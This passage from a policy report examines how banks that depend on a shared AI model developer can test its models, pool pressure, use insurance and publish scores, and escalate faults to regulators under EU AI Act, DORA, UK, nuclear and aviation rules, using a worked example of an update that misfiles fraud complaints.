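The coordinating body could still discipline its own members. Each bank might deposit $10,000 when it joins and lose part of it for leaking a confidential report or failing to confirm that it had checked for faults. A small panel of outsiders should decide these cases, for the reasons King and Lenox gave. The body could also grade how well each bank monitors its AI and read the grades to the forty chief executives in private, though they would probably soon lose interest in grades that concern only one complaints assistant.

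Expulsion alone is a weak sanction, because an expelled bank still benefits when A repairs the model. Insurance discounts for members could change that. A bank that helps pay for the test of A's model gains $5,000 overall, while one that stays out gains $10,000. But if an insurer takes $6,000 off members' premiums, a member gains $11,000, and joining becomes the better choice.

### Would A notice a boycott?

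Suppose A earns $10 billion a year, including $20,000 from each bank's complaints assistant, or $640,000 from all thirty-two. If the banks left together, A would lose about 34 minutes' worth of revenue a year. The eight vendors that use A would have to rebuild their products on B's model, which would cost $1.6 million at $200,000 each.

The banks would also have a worse problem, because all forty would depend on B and could credibly threaten to leave it only if they were willing to go back to A.

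A boycott covering every use of A's models would hurt A more. If each of the thirty-two banks spends $5 million a year on the models for all purposes, they account for $160 million, or 1.6% of A's revenue, which is enough for A to notice. But the banks would have to replace their programming tools, document search and everything else at about the same time, and each would be tempted to let the others go first. An agreement to leave could also break competition law as a group boycott.

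A bank is easier to believe when it says it won't start anything new with A, because it gives up only products it doesn't yet have and can decide alone. Each bank could set its own rule against buying any assistant whose model misfiles more than 2% of fraud complaints in the Sector Test Set. Such rules would put real pressure on a vendor but much less on A.

### Whether insurers can reach the developer

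NEIL's success makes insurance look promising. General policies now cover a lot of AI risk without mentioning it, according to Trout and colleagues, and insurers have begun to add exclusions. Trout and colleagues want insurers to offer explicit AI cover and to require regular performance tests from the companies that buy it.

An insurer with enough customers could pay for the test of A's model. Repairing A's faults would save the thirty-two banks $320,000. If one insurer covered all of them and paid 80% of such losses, the test would cost it $160,000 and the repairs would save it $256,000. If four insurers each covered eight banks, each would save only $64,000, and none would pay for the test alone. The free-riding problem would move from the banks to their insurers. NEIL largely avoids this problem because nuclear utilities share it as an insurer.

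These savings disappear if the policy excludes A's faults. An insurer might understandably exclude them, since one bad update could produce thirty-two claims at once, but an insurer that never pays for A's mistakes has no reason to press A to fix them. A better policy for the banks would cover those mistakes only when the assistant runs on a version that has passed the Sector Test Set. Vendors would then ask A for a version that passes, because their customers would lose cover without one.

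Insurers have influenced manufacturers before. They founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the dangers of electricity, and it became a leading tester of electrical products. If builders and their insurers preferred tested lamps, a lamp maker had a reason to submit its own.

A's own insurance would be a more direct route. Trout and colleagues suggest that developers might need a mutual insurer, owned by its members, for the most catastrophic risks. The insurer could make cover depend on inspections, as NEIL does. But a rich developer might choose to bear its own losses, unless a law or its investors required insurance. The mutual would also focus mainly on catastrophes and give misfiled complaints low priority.

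### Publishing the test results

The coordinating body might achieve more by publishing how each model performs on the Sector Test Set. INPO keeps its grades private partly because, as its officials told GAO, publicity would make utilities defensive and less candid. That makes sense when members have to report their own faults to one another. But the coordinating body can test A's model from outside, so it depends less on A's candour.

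Publication can also reach customers outside banking. If a bad result persuaded buyers to move just 0.1% of A's business elsewhere, A would lose $10 million a year, nearly 16 times as much as in the complaints boycott. A hospital may not care how a model handles stolen cards, but the results would matter more if other industries ran similar tests and found similar faults.

The body should publish its method with the scores, and send A the results ten days before publication so that A can point out mistakes. It should also keep some of the test complaints secret and replace them regularly. Otherwise A could improve its score by training the model on those complaints, and the model would still misfile the banks' stolen-card reports as questions about opening hours.

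## Taking an unresolved problem to a public authority

A may lose some customers if its published scores are poor, but the scores can't force it to repair a model. If A still does nothing, the banks need a public authority with legal power over A, or over everyone who uses A's model. The United States has examples of both. Nuclear suppliers there must report their own defects, and the aviation authority can order every operator of a faulty aircraft to fix it or stop flying it.

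### Nuclear suppliers must report defects

The nuclear rule, 10 CFR Part 21, dates from 1977. It applies to plants and to firms that supply "basic components", roughly the parts a plant needs to shut down safely or limit an accident. *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance*, the rule's text in the eCFR (the US government's online edition of its regulations), usually counts a part as defective if it departs from the technical requirements in the purchase contract in a way that could create a substantial safety hazard. Such a hazard involves a "major reduction" in the protection of public health and safety.

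The deadlines, from eCFR's *Notification of failure to comply or existence of a defect*, are:

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Work out whether the problem is a reportable defect | 60 days from discovery |
| Send the regulator an interim report if that isn't finished | The same 60 days |
| Tell a director or senior officer about a defect | Five working days after the evaluation |
| Notify the regulator, the NRC | Two days after the officer hears |
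| Send the NRC a written report | 30 days after the officer hears |
| Tell purchasers, if the supplier can't evaluate the problem itself | Five working days after realising this |

A supplier that used all the time allowed would first notify the NRC of a defect about 69 days after discovery. "Discovery" also has a special meaning here. It is the moment when the supplier completes the document that first identifies the problem, so slow paperwork delays the start of the clock. (The preferred way to send the first notice is still by fax.)

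The duty to tell purchasers would be especially useful for AI, because A may know that its new version answers some questions differently without knowing whether this hides fraud reports. Under a similar rule, A would have to tell its vendors within five working days of realising that it couldn't judge the risk, and the vendors could run the tests themselves. The written report to the NRC must also state how many of the defective parts are in use and where, what the supplier is doing about them, and what advice it has given purchasers.

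A customer can also start the process, because anyone may report a suspected nuclear defect to the NRC, which withholds the person's identity as far as the law allows.

Copying Part 21 for AI would raise two difficulties. A supplier can depart from a contract's technical requirements only if the contract sets some, and A's terms with its vendors probably set none about fraud complaints. The rule also exempts suppliers of "commercial grade" items, which are ordinary goods not designed specifically for nuclear safety, and places the duty to report on whoever checks the item and approves it for nuclear use. A sells a general-purpose model to all kinds of customers, so a close copy of the rule might exempt A and leave the vendor responsible for reporting.

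One can reasonably argue against that reading. For nuclear plants, an item isn't commercial grade if the buyer can verify its important characteristics only by inspecting it during manufacture. A language model seems closer to such an item than to a standard bolt, because no test after delivery covers everything a customer might write.

### Aviation authorities can bind every operator

An aircraft maker must report to the FAA within 24 hours of determining that a defect in its product has caused one of 13 listed occurrences, such as an engine failure or a fire, according to the eCFR. It must also report a defect that could cause one if the product has left its quality system. A report due at the weekend can wait until Monday.

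The FAA receives reports of failures from operators as well as makers. The eCFR's *Service difficulty reports* requires commuter and charter operators to report certain failures, so the FAA can learn of one even if the maker doesn't report it.

The FAA can then issue an airworthiness directive, a legally enforceable rule about a particular product. eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives* allows this only when the product is unsafe and the same problem is likely to exist or develop in others of the same design. The directive specifies inspections, repairs or limits on use. Anyone who operates an affected aircraft without complying breaks the law on every flight.

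The FAA usually publishes a proposed airworthiness directive and invites comments before issuing it. In an emergency, it can send the directive straight to registered owners and operators, and the directive takes effect as soon as they receive it, according to FAA's *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)*. If the design needs changing, the maker must submit a new design when the FAA asks, and then give operators the details.

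A directive mainly binds operators, so the FAA can protect passengers before the maker has agreed to anything. Similarly, a bank supervisor with no authority over A could tell all thirty-two banks not to use a particular version of A's model to sort complaints unless staff reread the results. The second condition for a directive would be easy to meet, since every bank on that version uses the same model.

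One vendor's software may have a filter that catches the fault, and the vendor's four banks would resent an order to reread everything. In aviation, anyone can propose a different way to comply, and the FAA approves it if it gives an acceptable level of safety.

### When to stop negotiating

AI has no equivalent of either system, so the banks' coordinating body has to decide for itself when talking to A has become pointless. It should write down the conditions before there is a dispute. For the complaints assistant, the body could approach an authority when:

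- A misses the ten-working-day deadline without a repair or an explanation;
- A refuses in writing;
- A's second attempt at a repair fails the same test cases;
- waiting any longer could cost customers a lot of money.

In the last case, the body shouldn't wait for the ten days to run out. In every case, it should first confirm that the fault is in the model rather than the vendors' instructions, because an authority that receives one mistaken complaint will take longer to consider the next. The body can also keep talking to A after filing, since A's engineers may fix the fault while the lawyers are still drafting.

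### What evidence to assemble

The old version of the model is the evidence most likely to disappear. The body should run the Sector Test Set on both versions while A still offers them, and save every answer with the exact version names, dates and settings. Without these records, nobody outside A can show that the old version did better once A has withdrawn it.

The file should also contain the vendors' instructions, the error rates with the number of complaints checked, the harm to customers, and all correspondence with A. According to ai-act-law.eu, a complaint to the EU about a model developer must give the developer's contact point, the facts, the legal provisions concerned, and the reason for believing the developer broke them. Finding a provision that A has broken is usually the difficult part.

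The banks should assume that A will read some of the file. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that companies can see complaints against them when they exercise their right to defend themselves, and that the European Commission keeps complainants' personal data for ten years after closing a case. Under the Commission's procedural rules, A gets access only after it receives preliminary findings, and business secrets stay hidden from A itself. If a vendor doesn't send a redacted version when the Commission asks for one, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. It is easier to prepare that version at the start, with the banks' names removed.

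The file can also hurt the banks. Reed and colleagues warn that careful monitoring creates evidence of what a firm knew, and that one finding can put the firm in breach of several sets of rules at once. A bank that has recorded 400 misfiled fraud reports therefore needs to document just as carefully what it did about them.

### Which EU route is open to a bank

The EU AI Act has one complaint route for firms that build on a model and another for everybody else. Under Article 89(2), a downstream provider may complain to the Commission about a model developer. The Act defines a downstream provider as a provider of an AI system that integrates an AI model (SpringLex, *Article 89 Monitoring actions*). A vendor that builds a model into its product therefore qualifies, but a bank that only uses the product does not.

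The bank can use Article 85, which lets any person or organisation complain about a breach of the Act to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules. But the authority's duty is weak. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85 Right to Lodge a Complaint with a Market Surveillance Authority*, it must take the complaint into account in its work and follow its own procedures.

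In some cases the complaint goes to the Commission's AI Office instead. Since the July 2026 amendments, published on EUR-Lex, the Office has been the only authority for most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and for systems built into very large online platforms. The right route therefore depends on what the bank bought:

| What the bank did | Where a complaint goes |
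|---|---|
| Bought an assistant from a vendor that uses A's model | The bank: national authority, Article 85. The vendor: Commission, Article 89(2) |
| Built its own assistant on A's model | Commission, Article 89(2) |
| Bought an assistant directly from A | AI Office, Article 85 |
| Bought a credit-scoring system from a vendor | Usually the national financial supervisor, Article 85 |

The first row describes the forty banks. They can complain under Article 85, but they have almost no breach to allege, because sorting complaints probably isn't a high-risk use and the Act puts few duties on other systems. The credit-scoring bank would have more to allege once the postponed high-risk duties begin. The AI Office's own form doesn't help with A's model either, because the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* excludes complaints about model developers' duties.

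So the bank has to persuade its vendor to file. According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), the vendor must name itself, explain why it counts as a downstream provider, and then email a signed form. Only the Commission's separate whistleblower tool accepts anonymous reports, and it is for individuals with a professional connection to AI providers or deployers. An engineer at A could use it, and one at the vendor might be able to.

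The complaint must concern Articles 53 to 55, which cover documentation, information for downstream providers, copyright and a summary of the training data. For the most powerful models, they also cover risk assessment, serious incidents and cybersecurity. They do not forbid a developer from releasing a version that is worse at spotting stolen cards, so the vendor would have to argue that A failed to explain the weakness, which is not the complaint the banks care about.

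Under Article 90, a scientific panel of independent experts can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or is powerful enough to face the stricter duties. Outsiders can't issue an alert themselves, but the banks could send their results to a panel member. Misfiled complaints at thirty-two banks probably wouldn't qualify, whereas a flaw that let criminals empty accounts across several countries might.

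No complaint under Article 89(2) appears to be publicly known, and PPC Land's account of the new channels mentions none. However, the Commission handles complaints confidentially, so a vendor may have filed one.

It is still early, as these dates show:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The AI Office's sole authority over the systems described above |
| 2 August 2026 | The right to complain under Article 89(2), and fines for model developers |
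| 10 August 2026 | The Commission's procedural rules |
| 2 August 2027 | Fines for developers of models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, such as credit scoring |

### What the AI Office can order

To find out what a developer has done, the AI Office can demand documents and, if those aren't enough, access to the model. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), that access can include the source code, the model's parameters and the servers it runs on. The Commission can make a developer switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators tried. It can also appoint outside experts, after checking their contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months.

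The Commission can then ask A to comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If A breaks the rules intentionally or through negligence, the maximum fine is 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. With revenue of $10 billion, A could face a fine of up to $300 million, nearly 470 times what it earns from the thirty-two banks' complaints assistants. A fine for a documentation failure would very likely be far smaller, but the possibility of one would at least lead A's lawyers to read the letter.

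In urgent cases, the Commission can act before it opens formal proceedings, including by keeping a model off the market. To do so, it needs initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

Ordinary cases will take longer. A has at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings, in up to 50 pages plus evidence, and the Commission has no deadline for its decision. The Commission doesn't have to open proceedings when a vendor complains, but if it does, it must hear the vendor before closing them.

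The AI Office has a firmer duty to respond to national authorities than to complainants. If a national authority asks it to examine a system under the Office's sole authority, the Office must say within four months whether it will act, and give reasons if it won't. If A sold the assistant itself, this rule would help, and the Office could also inspect A's premises in the EU. The Commission could then impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, or about $1.4 million a day for A. A bank that buys a finished product from a developer therefore has better official support than one that buys from a small vendor.

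### Routes in the United States

American rules for AI developers focus on catastrophes. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from large developers.

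A customer can start this process, because members of the public may report incidents to the same office. But the law's definition of an incident mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. A misfiled fraud report falls well outside that definition, and the office doesn't have to give a decision to anyone who reports an incident.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The office in charge will be part of the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises many banks, so a bank may know whom to call. But the duty to report falls on the developer and again concerns severe harm. The bank would make more progress by raising its problem with the department as its supervisor.

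Several federal bills on AI are pending in December 2026. Two that senators introduced in September 2025 would treat customers very differently:

- The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would make developers submit advanced models to a Department of Energy testing programme before release. A customer couldn't trigger a test.
- The AI LEAD Act would let people harmed by an AI system sue its developer under product liability rules. A customer who lost money to fraud could probably start a case. It is less clear that a bank could.

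Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 lapses, and somebody has to introduce it again. In any later bill, a bank should look for an office that accepts complaints from businesses, a deadline for that office to respond, and a definition of harm that includes ordinary financial losses.

Until then, the Federal Trade Commission may be the most practical federal agency to report to. It can act against a company that makes deceptive claims, for example if A advertised its new version as more accurate at detecting fraud when A knew it wasn't. Anyone can send it a report, but it doesn't resolve individual disputes, so the banks might never learn what it did with their report.

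### Comparing the routes

The table sets each route against the five parts of an external escalation path. The first column also shows who can start it.

| Route | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient's power | Duty to respond | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear defect report (supplier, or anyone) | Possible substantial safety hazard | 60 days to evaluate; two days to notify once an officer knows | NRC can fine officers who knowingly stay silent | Supplier must answer the NRC's questions | NRC withholds names where the law allows |
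| Airworthiness directive (maker or operator reports) | Unsafe condition likely in other aircraft of that design | 24 hours for the maker's report | FAA can bind operators and require a new design | None towards whoever reported | None in these rules |
| EU Article 89(2) (vendor) | Breach of Articles 53 to 55 | None for the Commission | Fines, restriction or withdrawal | Must hear the vendor before closing a case it prompted | None for the vendor's business |
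| EU Article 85 (anyone) | Breach of the AI Act | None in the Article | Over the vendor's system; over A only if A sells the system | Must take the complaint into account | AI Office won't accept anonymous complaints |
| EU Article 90 (scientific panel) | Concrete risk at EU level, or a model that should face stricter duties | None | The same as Article 89(2) | None towards outsiders | Not relevant to outsiders |
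| California SB 53 (developer or public) | Critical safety incident | 15 days for the developer | Penalties up to $1 million per violation | None towards customers | For developers' staff |
| New York RAISE Act (developer) | Serious safety incident | 72 hours for the developer | State penalties | None towards customers | None for customers |

The authorities that receive complaints about AI suppliers do have power, but the main weakness for the banks is the narrow grounds for complaining. A complaint against A has to show a missing document or a near-catastrophe, whereas a nuclear supplier has to act on a fault in its own product.

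### A refuses to reverse an update

Suppose the forty banks are in the EU and A releases a new version of its model. Vendors can still choose the old version for 30 days. The body runs both versions on 1,000 invented fraud complaints. The old version misfiles eight and the new one misfiles 60.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | A releases the new version |
| 3 | The body compares the versions; vendors switch back to the old one |
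| 4 | The body asks A to repair the fault or keep the old version; vendors ask A what it knows about the weakness |
| 18 | A refuses, saying that the new version is better overall, and doesn't answer the vendors' question |
| 20 | All eight vendors file a complaint together; the banks tell their supervisor |
| 30 | A withdraws the old version |

By day 18, A has had ten working days to act on the body's letter and 14 days, the normal limit under the EU's Code of Practice, to answer the vendors. The body therefore stops negotiating.

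Filing a joint complaint with a regulator gives the vendors some protection against retaliation. Supplier A could quietly drop one vendor and blame a technical problem, but it would struggle to explain dropping all eight in the same month. A joint complaint is also much safer under competition law than a joint refusal to buy.

The vendors argue that A has broken Article 53 because its documentation doesn't give them a good understanding of the new version's limitations. A replies, reasonably, that it completed the official form, which has no field for known weaknesses. The vendors' stronger argument is that A didn't answer a specific question they asked, though it could have done so from its own tests. If A has signed the Code, it promised to answer such questions. If it hasn't, the Commission has to decide how much Article 53 requires on its own.

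The vendors also ask for urgent measures. They will probably not get them, because the Commission has to show serious damage, and a card blocked two days late does far less harm than that.

### What the banks do meanwhile

The banks stay responsible for their customers' complaints while the Commission considers the case. Reed and colleagues describe how the Dutch tax authority defended a scoring system that had wrongly marked thousands of benefit applicants as suspected fraudsters. It argued that no human had decided to discriminate and that the AI was poorly understood. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this defence because the tax authority had chosen to use the system.

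If 50 of the 500 complaints that each bank receives every week report fraud, the thirty-two banks together receive 1,600 fraud reports a week. The old version would misfile about 13 of them, and the new version would misfile 96. That is nearly 5,000 a year with the new version, so the banks can't simply wait.

They have two realistic choices after day 30:

| | Staff reread every complaint not marked as fraud | Vendors move to B's model |
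|---|---|---|
| Work | About 7.5 hours a week per bank, at a minute each | Each vendor rebuilds its product |
| Cost per bank | $300 a week, at $40 an hour | $50,000, if each vendor passes on its $200,000 |
| Available | Immediately | After months of work and testing |

The total cost of rereading would stay below the cost of moving to B for more than three years. If staff catch nine in ten of the misfiled reports, about ten a week will still get through across the sector, slightly fewer than with the old version alone. Staff become less attentive over time, so the body should add a few invented fraud reports to the pile each week and count how many they find.

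If the vendors win, the Commission can make A document the weakness properly. That would warn firms in other industries that use the same model, and A might choose to repair the fault rather than describe it in writing. But the Commission has no obvious ground for ordering A to restore the old version, so the vendors could win and still have a model that misfiles 6% of fraud reports.

The banks' supervisor can act sooner, because it already has authority over them. In the first week, it could require all thirty-two banks to reread complaints sorted by the new version, exempting any bank whose vendor gets the error rate on the Sector Test Set below 2%. If one vendor does that with a better filter, its four banks can stop rereading, and the other seven vendors will have a good reason to copy the filter.

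## Supervising critical providers directly

The banks' supervisor can make thirty-two banks reread their complaints, but it can't make A's engineers explain why the new version is worse. Supervisors have traditionally regulated banks and held each bank responsible for its own suppliers. That works if a bank can replace a supplier that performs badly, but less well when most banks depend on the same supplier and none can influence it.

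Some financial authorities have therefore gained powers over the suppliers themselves. In the EU and the UK, public authorities designate suppliers for direct oversight when much of a sector depends on them. These suppliers are called critical third parties. The United States has an older power that does not require designation.

### American examiners follow the work

Many American banks couldn't afford a computer in the early 1960s, so they shared computers or paid other companies for processing. Congress responded in 1962 with what is now the Bank Service Company Act. The Act lets federal regulators examine clerical or accounting work that another company does for a bank as if the bank were doing it on its own premises. The bank has to tell its regulator about the arrangement within 30 days.

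The regulators jointly examine the companies that matter most to banks and grade them from 1 to 5. Client banks can get a copy of the findings. Examiners have also visited large technology companies. In April 2019, a Federal Reserve team inspected an Amazon cloud facility in Virginia.

If the forty banks were American, examiners could very probably visit their vendors, because sorting complaints is clerical work. It is less clear that they could visit A. The Act covers work that a bank arranges "by contract or otherwise", which may be broad enough to include a supplier's supplier. But A could argue that it sells a general-purpose model to software companies and does no work for banks.

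Regulators can also lose this kind of power. Congress gave the credit union regulator a similar power in 1998, amid worries about the year 2000 computer bug, and let it expire at the end of 2001. For two decades afterwards, credit union examiners could review a vendor only with the vendor's permission.

### How the EU chooses critical providers

DORA, the EU law that makes financial firms keep registers of their suppliers, lets the three European Supervisory Authorities designate a technology provider as critical. The law's text on EUR-Lex sets out four criteria, and the authorities have to base the designation on all of them:

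- how far a large failure at the provider would affect financial services, given the number of firms it serves and their assets;
- how many systemically important institutions rely on it;
- how far firms rely on it for critical or important functions, directly or through a subcontractor;
- how hard it would be to replace, because there are few alternatives or because moving is costly or risky.

The third criterion is especially useful for AI because it lets the authorities count banks that have never signed a contract with A. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1502* (2024) splits the assessment into two steps. The first is mostly numerical and includes the share of firms that a provider serves. The second looks more closely at the providers that meet the first step's criteria. In its summary of comments on the draft, the European Commission recorded complaints that thresholds such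 as 10% were low and would catch many providers.

In November 2025 the European Supervisory Authorities designated 19 critical ICT providers, using data from firms' registers (EIOPA, *European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers*, 2025). The list includes the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM and Bloomberg (National Technology News, *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*). It also includes data centre operators and telecoms companies.

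After the authorities tell a provider the result of their assessment, it has six weeks to respond. If they designate it, oversight starts within a month, and the provider must tell its financial customers. A provider that isn't on the list can apply to be added, and the authorities then have six months to decide.

### What the lead overseer can demand

Each critical provider has a lead overseer. This is whichever of the three authorities is responsible for the largest share of the provider's users, measured by assets. For a developer whose financial customers are banks, it would be the European Banking Authority.

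The overseer writes an annual plan for the provider and works with a team that includes national supervisors. It can demand contracts, audit reports and incident reports, question the provider's representatives, and inspect its offices. It can then recommend changes, for example to how the provider rolls out updates. DORA also lists patching as a subject for recommendations, and in December 2026 *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reported calls for authorities to act on big technology companies' poor patching.

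Under DORA, the overseer can fine a provider for withholding information, resisting an inspection or failing to report on its remedies, but not for ignoring a recommendation. The fine is up to 1% of the provider's average daily worldwide turnover for each day, for at most six months. With revenue of $10 billion, A would pay up to $274,000 a day, or roughly $50 million in total. A has 60 days to say that it will follow a recommendation or explain why it won't. If A doesn't answer, or explains itself poorly, the overseer normally publishes A's name and the nature of the problem.

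### Enforcing a recommendation through customers

Any further pressure on A comes through the banks. National supervisors tell them about the risks behind the recommendation, which each bank must take into account. If a bank does too little, its supervisor can, as a last resort, order it to stop using all or part of A's service until A has dealt with the problem, or even to end its contract with A.

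Suppose that A is a critical provider and the overseer has just finished inspecting how it releases new versions:

| Step | Approximate day |
|---|---|
| The inspection ends | 0 |
| The overseer recommends that A keep each old version until customers have tested the new one | By 90 |
| A refuses and gives its reasons | By 150 |
| National supervisors warn banks that have done too little about the risk | Soon after 150, if they act quickly |
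| Supervisors order those banks to suspend the service | By 210 |

The new version misfiles 96 fraud reports a week across the thirty-two banks, which would add up to about 2,900 over those 30 weeks if nobody reread the complaints. The authorities could move faster, since the law's deadlines are upper limits. They could also take longer, because a national supervisor must warn a bank that it thinks has done too little, and DORA sets no deadline for that warning. A might have replaced the model by then.

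A supervisor can order a suspension only if a bank hasn't dealt with the risk properly. A bank whose staff carefully reread complaints arguably has, so its diligence could protect supplier A from losing a customer.

Still, supervisors can order all thirty-two banks to stop using A, which the banks can't safely agree to do themselves. Suspending the complaints assistants would cost A only $640,000 a year. Suspending every use of A's models could cost it $160 million, but supervisors would need to show that the risk extended to all those uses. They also have to give the banks time to move and consider whether a suspension would disrupt them, which makes the order harder to issue the more a bank depends on A.

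### The UK's critical third parties

The UK's system comes from the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023. The Treasury decides which providers to designate, and the Bank of England, the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers) oversee them together. Their rules took effect on 1 January 2025, before the Treasury had designated any providers.

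The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026. They cover Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, but only the systemic services these companies sell to financial firms. *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Treasury found more than 65% of UK organisations rely on the four for their infrastructure. That figure covers organisations in general and combines the four companies, so it doesn't show how many banks would be in trouble if one provider failed.

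The companies must test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents, according to Claims Journal's *UK to Regulate Cloud Service Providers Microsoft, Google And Others* (2026). The regulators' rules also cover how a provider manages changes to its services and risks from its own suppliers. Both would be useful for AI. If designated by the Treasury, A would need an orderly process for replacing a model that many banks use.

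The British regulators can direct a provider to act, criticise it publicly, or restrict or forbid its services to financial firms. The 2023 Act relies on these sanctions rather than fines. Three of the four designated companies are legally based in Ireland or Luxembourg, so the regulators need foreign help to supervise them. The regulators signed a cooperation agreement with the European authorities in January 2026.

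On 24 November 2026 the regulators asked for views on who should pay for this oversight and how much. The consultation covers the principles for charging, the fee model and the basis for calculating fees, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026). The regulators also asked for income figures from the four companies and from others that think the Treasury may designate them. Responses are due by 19 January 2027.

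The method of dividing the cost of oversight makes a large difference to what each provider pays. Suppose it costs £4 million a year to oversee two providers, one with £300 million of income from systemic services and the other with £100 million. If they split the bill equally, each pays £2 million. If they pay in proportion to income, the larger pays £3 million and the smaller £1 million. A specialist AI developer with few financial customers would prefer the second method, even if its unfamiliar technology took up more of the regulators' time. In the EU, DORA already charges critical providers the full cost of oversight, in proportion to their turnover.

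### Where model developers stand

In early December 2026 neither the EU nor the UK had designated a specialist model developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December indicated that such companies were likely to meet DORA's criteria in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, DORA's joint oversight director, said AI companies had expressed interest in joining. There is no timetable. *Evropské banky v zajetí amerických technologií. Pomůže regulace?* (2026), published by První zprávy on 8 December, reported that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was yet on the list of designated providers.

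A company that wants a supervisor probably expects designation to reassure cautious banks. A developer might also hope that one official inspection would replace dozens of questionnaires, although neither system excuses banks from doing their own checks.

Direct supervision already partly covers some AI developers. Google sells its own models through Google Cloud, which both the EU and the UK have designated as critical. DORA's criteria apply to all the technology services a corporate group provides, so the overseer has a reasonable basis for asking how Google tests a model that banks use. It has no equivalent power over OpenAI, even if a bank uses both companies' models for the same job.

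OpenAI does face direct supervision under another EU law, the Digital Services Act. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Act. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that OpenAI must now assess and reduce the risks of ChatGPT's search function and submit to independent audits. This is little help to a bank whose vendor uses an OpenAI model through the API.

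In January 2026, the UK House of Commons Treasury Committee urged the government to designate the AI and cloud providers that the financial sector depends on most. The July list covered only the cloud part of that request.

### Would developer A qualify?

Suppose the forty banks are the only banks in the EU. On the complaints assistant alone, A's case for designation looks like this:

| Criterion | Evidence | Does it favour designation? |
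|---|---|---|
| Effect of a failure | A serves 80% of banks, with 80% of bank assets | Yes, if enough banks treat complaints handling as critical |
| Important banks | Each bank holds 2.5% of the sector's assets | Only if the authorities count banks of that size as systemically important |
| Critical functions | Staff can sort complaints by hand | Doubtful |
| Difficulty of replacement | B has a model; moving would take months and cost $1.6 million | Doubtful |

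The first row depends on the banks' judgement. If the threshold is 10%, A reaches it once four of its thirty-two banks classify complaints handling as critical. If none does, A's share is zero, and it may not appear in their registers. Each of the ten vendors has four customers, so they could all reach 10% too. This shows why some firms thought the threshold was low, although the vendors would presumably fail the other tests because they are small and easy to replace.

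A therefore probably wouldn't qualify if the banks used its models only to handle complaints. It would be much more likely to qualify if they also used the models to detect fraud, assess loans and write software. Some of those functions are more clearly critical, and a bank that left A would have to replace everything at once. However, the real EU has several thousand banks, and thirty-two small ones would be far fewer than 10% of them.

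### The case for direct oversight

Apart from its leverage, an overseer's main advantage is its view of the whole sector. The banks' coordinating body knows only what its members report and what A chooses to disclose. The overseer can demand A's own incident reports and compare them with every firm's register. It can also start an investigation without waiting for a vendor to complain and risk its business.

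Dependence on suppliers is common enough to justify supervising them directly. Denis Beau, first deputy governor of the French central bank, told the Paris conference that 60% of the serious incidents reported to French supervisors were directly or indirectly connected with outside providers. The share that providers caused could be much lower, since "connected" is a loose word. Even so, individual banks probably could not manage these risks alone.

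### The case against

A may pass the cost of oversight on to its customers. If its fee were $3 million a year and its thirty-two banks split it equally, each would pay $93,750, about 24 times its share of the pooled audit. The overseer would examine much more than the complaints assistant, but a bank that uses A's model only for that assistant would reasonably feel overcharged.

Banks may also check A less carefully if they think an official is doing it for them, a problem economists call moral hazard. Both systems leave banks responsible for their suppliers, and the British rules forbid providers from suggesting that designation means approval. Designation could still reassure purchasing managers about A, and so increase the concentration that led to A's designation. Both systems are too new for anyone to know whether this happens.

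Foreign parent companies are harder to supervise. Under DORA, a financial firm may use a critical provider from outside the EU only if the provider sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of designation. The overseer can inspect premises abroad only if the provider consents and the foreign authority doesn't object. If A trained its models in California and sold them from Dublin, inspectors would be guaranteed access only to the sales office. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reported similar doubts about the cloud companies. The overseer can, however, take a refusal into account when it writes its recommendations.

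The most serious doubt about supervising AI providers directly is whether regulators could examine a model's accuracy. British oversight covers only the resilience of a provider's services, and a model that answers every request in two seconds but misfiles 6% of fraud reports is still working in the ordinary sense. The regulators could ask A how it manages updates, but they would probably struggle to treat poor accuracy as a failure of resilience.

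DORA gives the overseer more room. The overseer's assessment covers the "quality" of services as well as their security and availability, and it includes testing. The overseer could reasonably ask A to compare the old and new versions before a release, or to offer both for 90 days. Setting a limit on misfiled fraud reports would require a bolder reading of the law. The examination teams must also have expertise in technology and operational risk, but that doesn't necessarily include language models.

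Biased answers are even further from this remit. Suppose A's model gives lower priority to complaints written in imperfect Finnish. The bank might break discrimination or consumer law by relying on it, but inspectors checking A's backup systems might never look for the problem. A financial regulator would have to decide to test for bias and be ready to defend its authority to do so.

### What other sectors could copy

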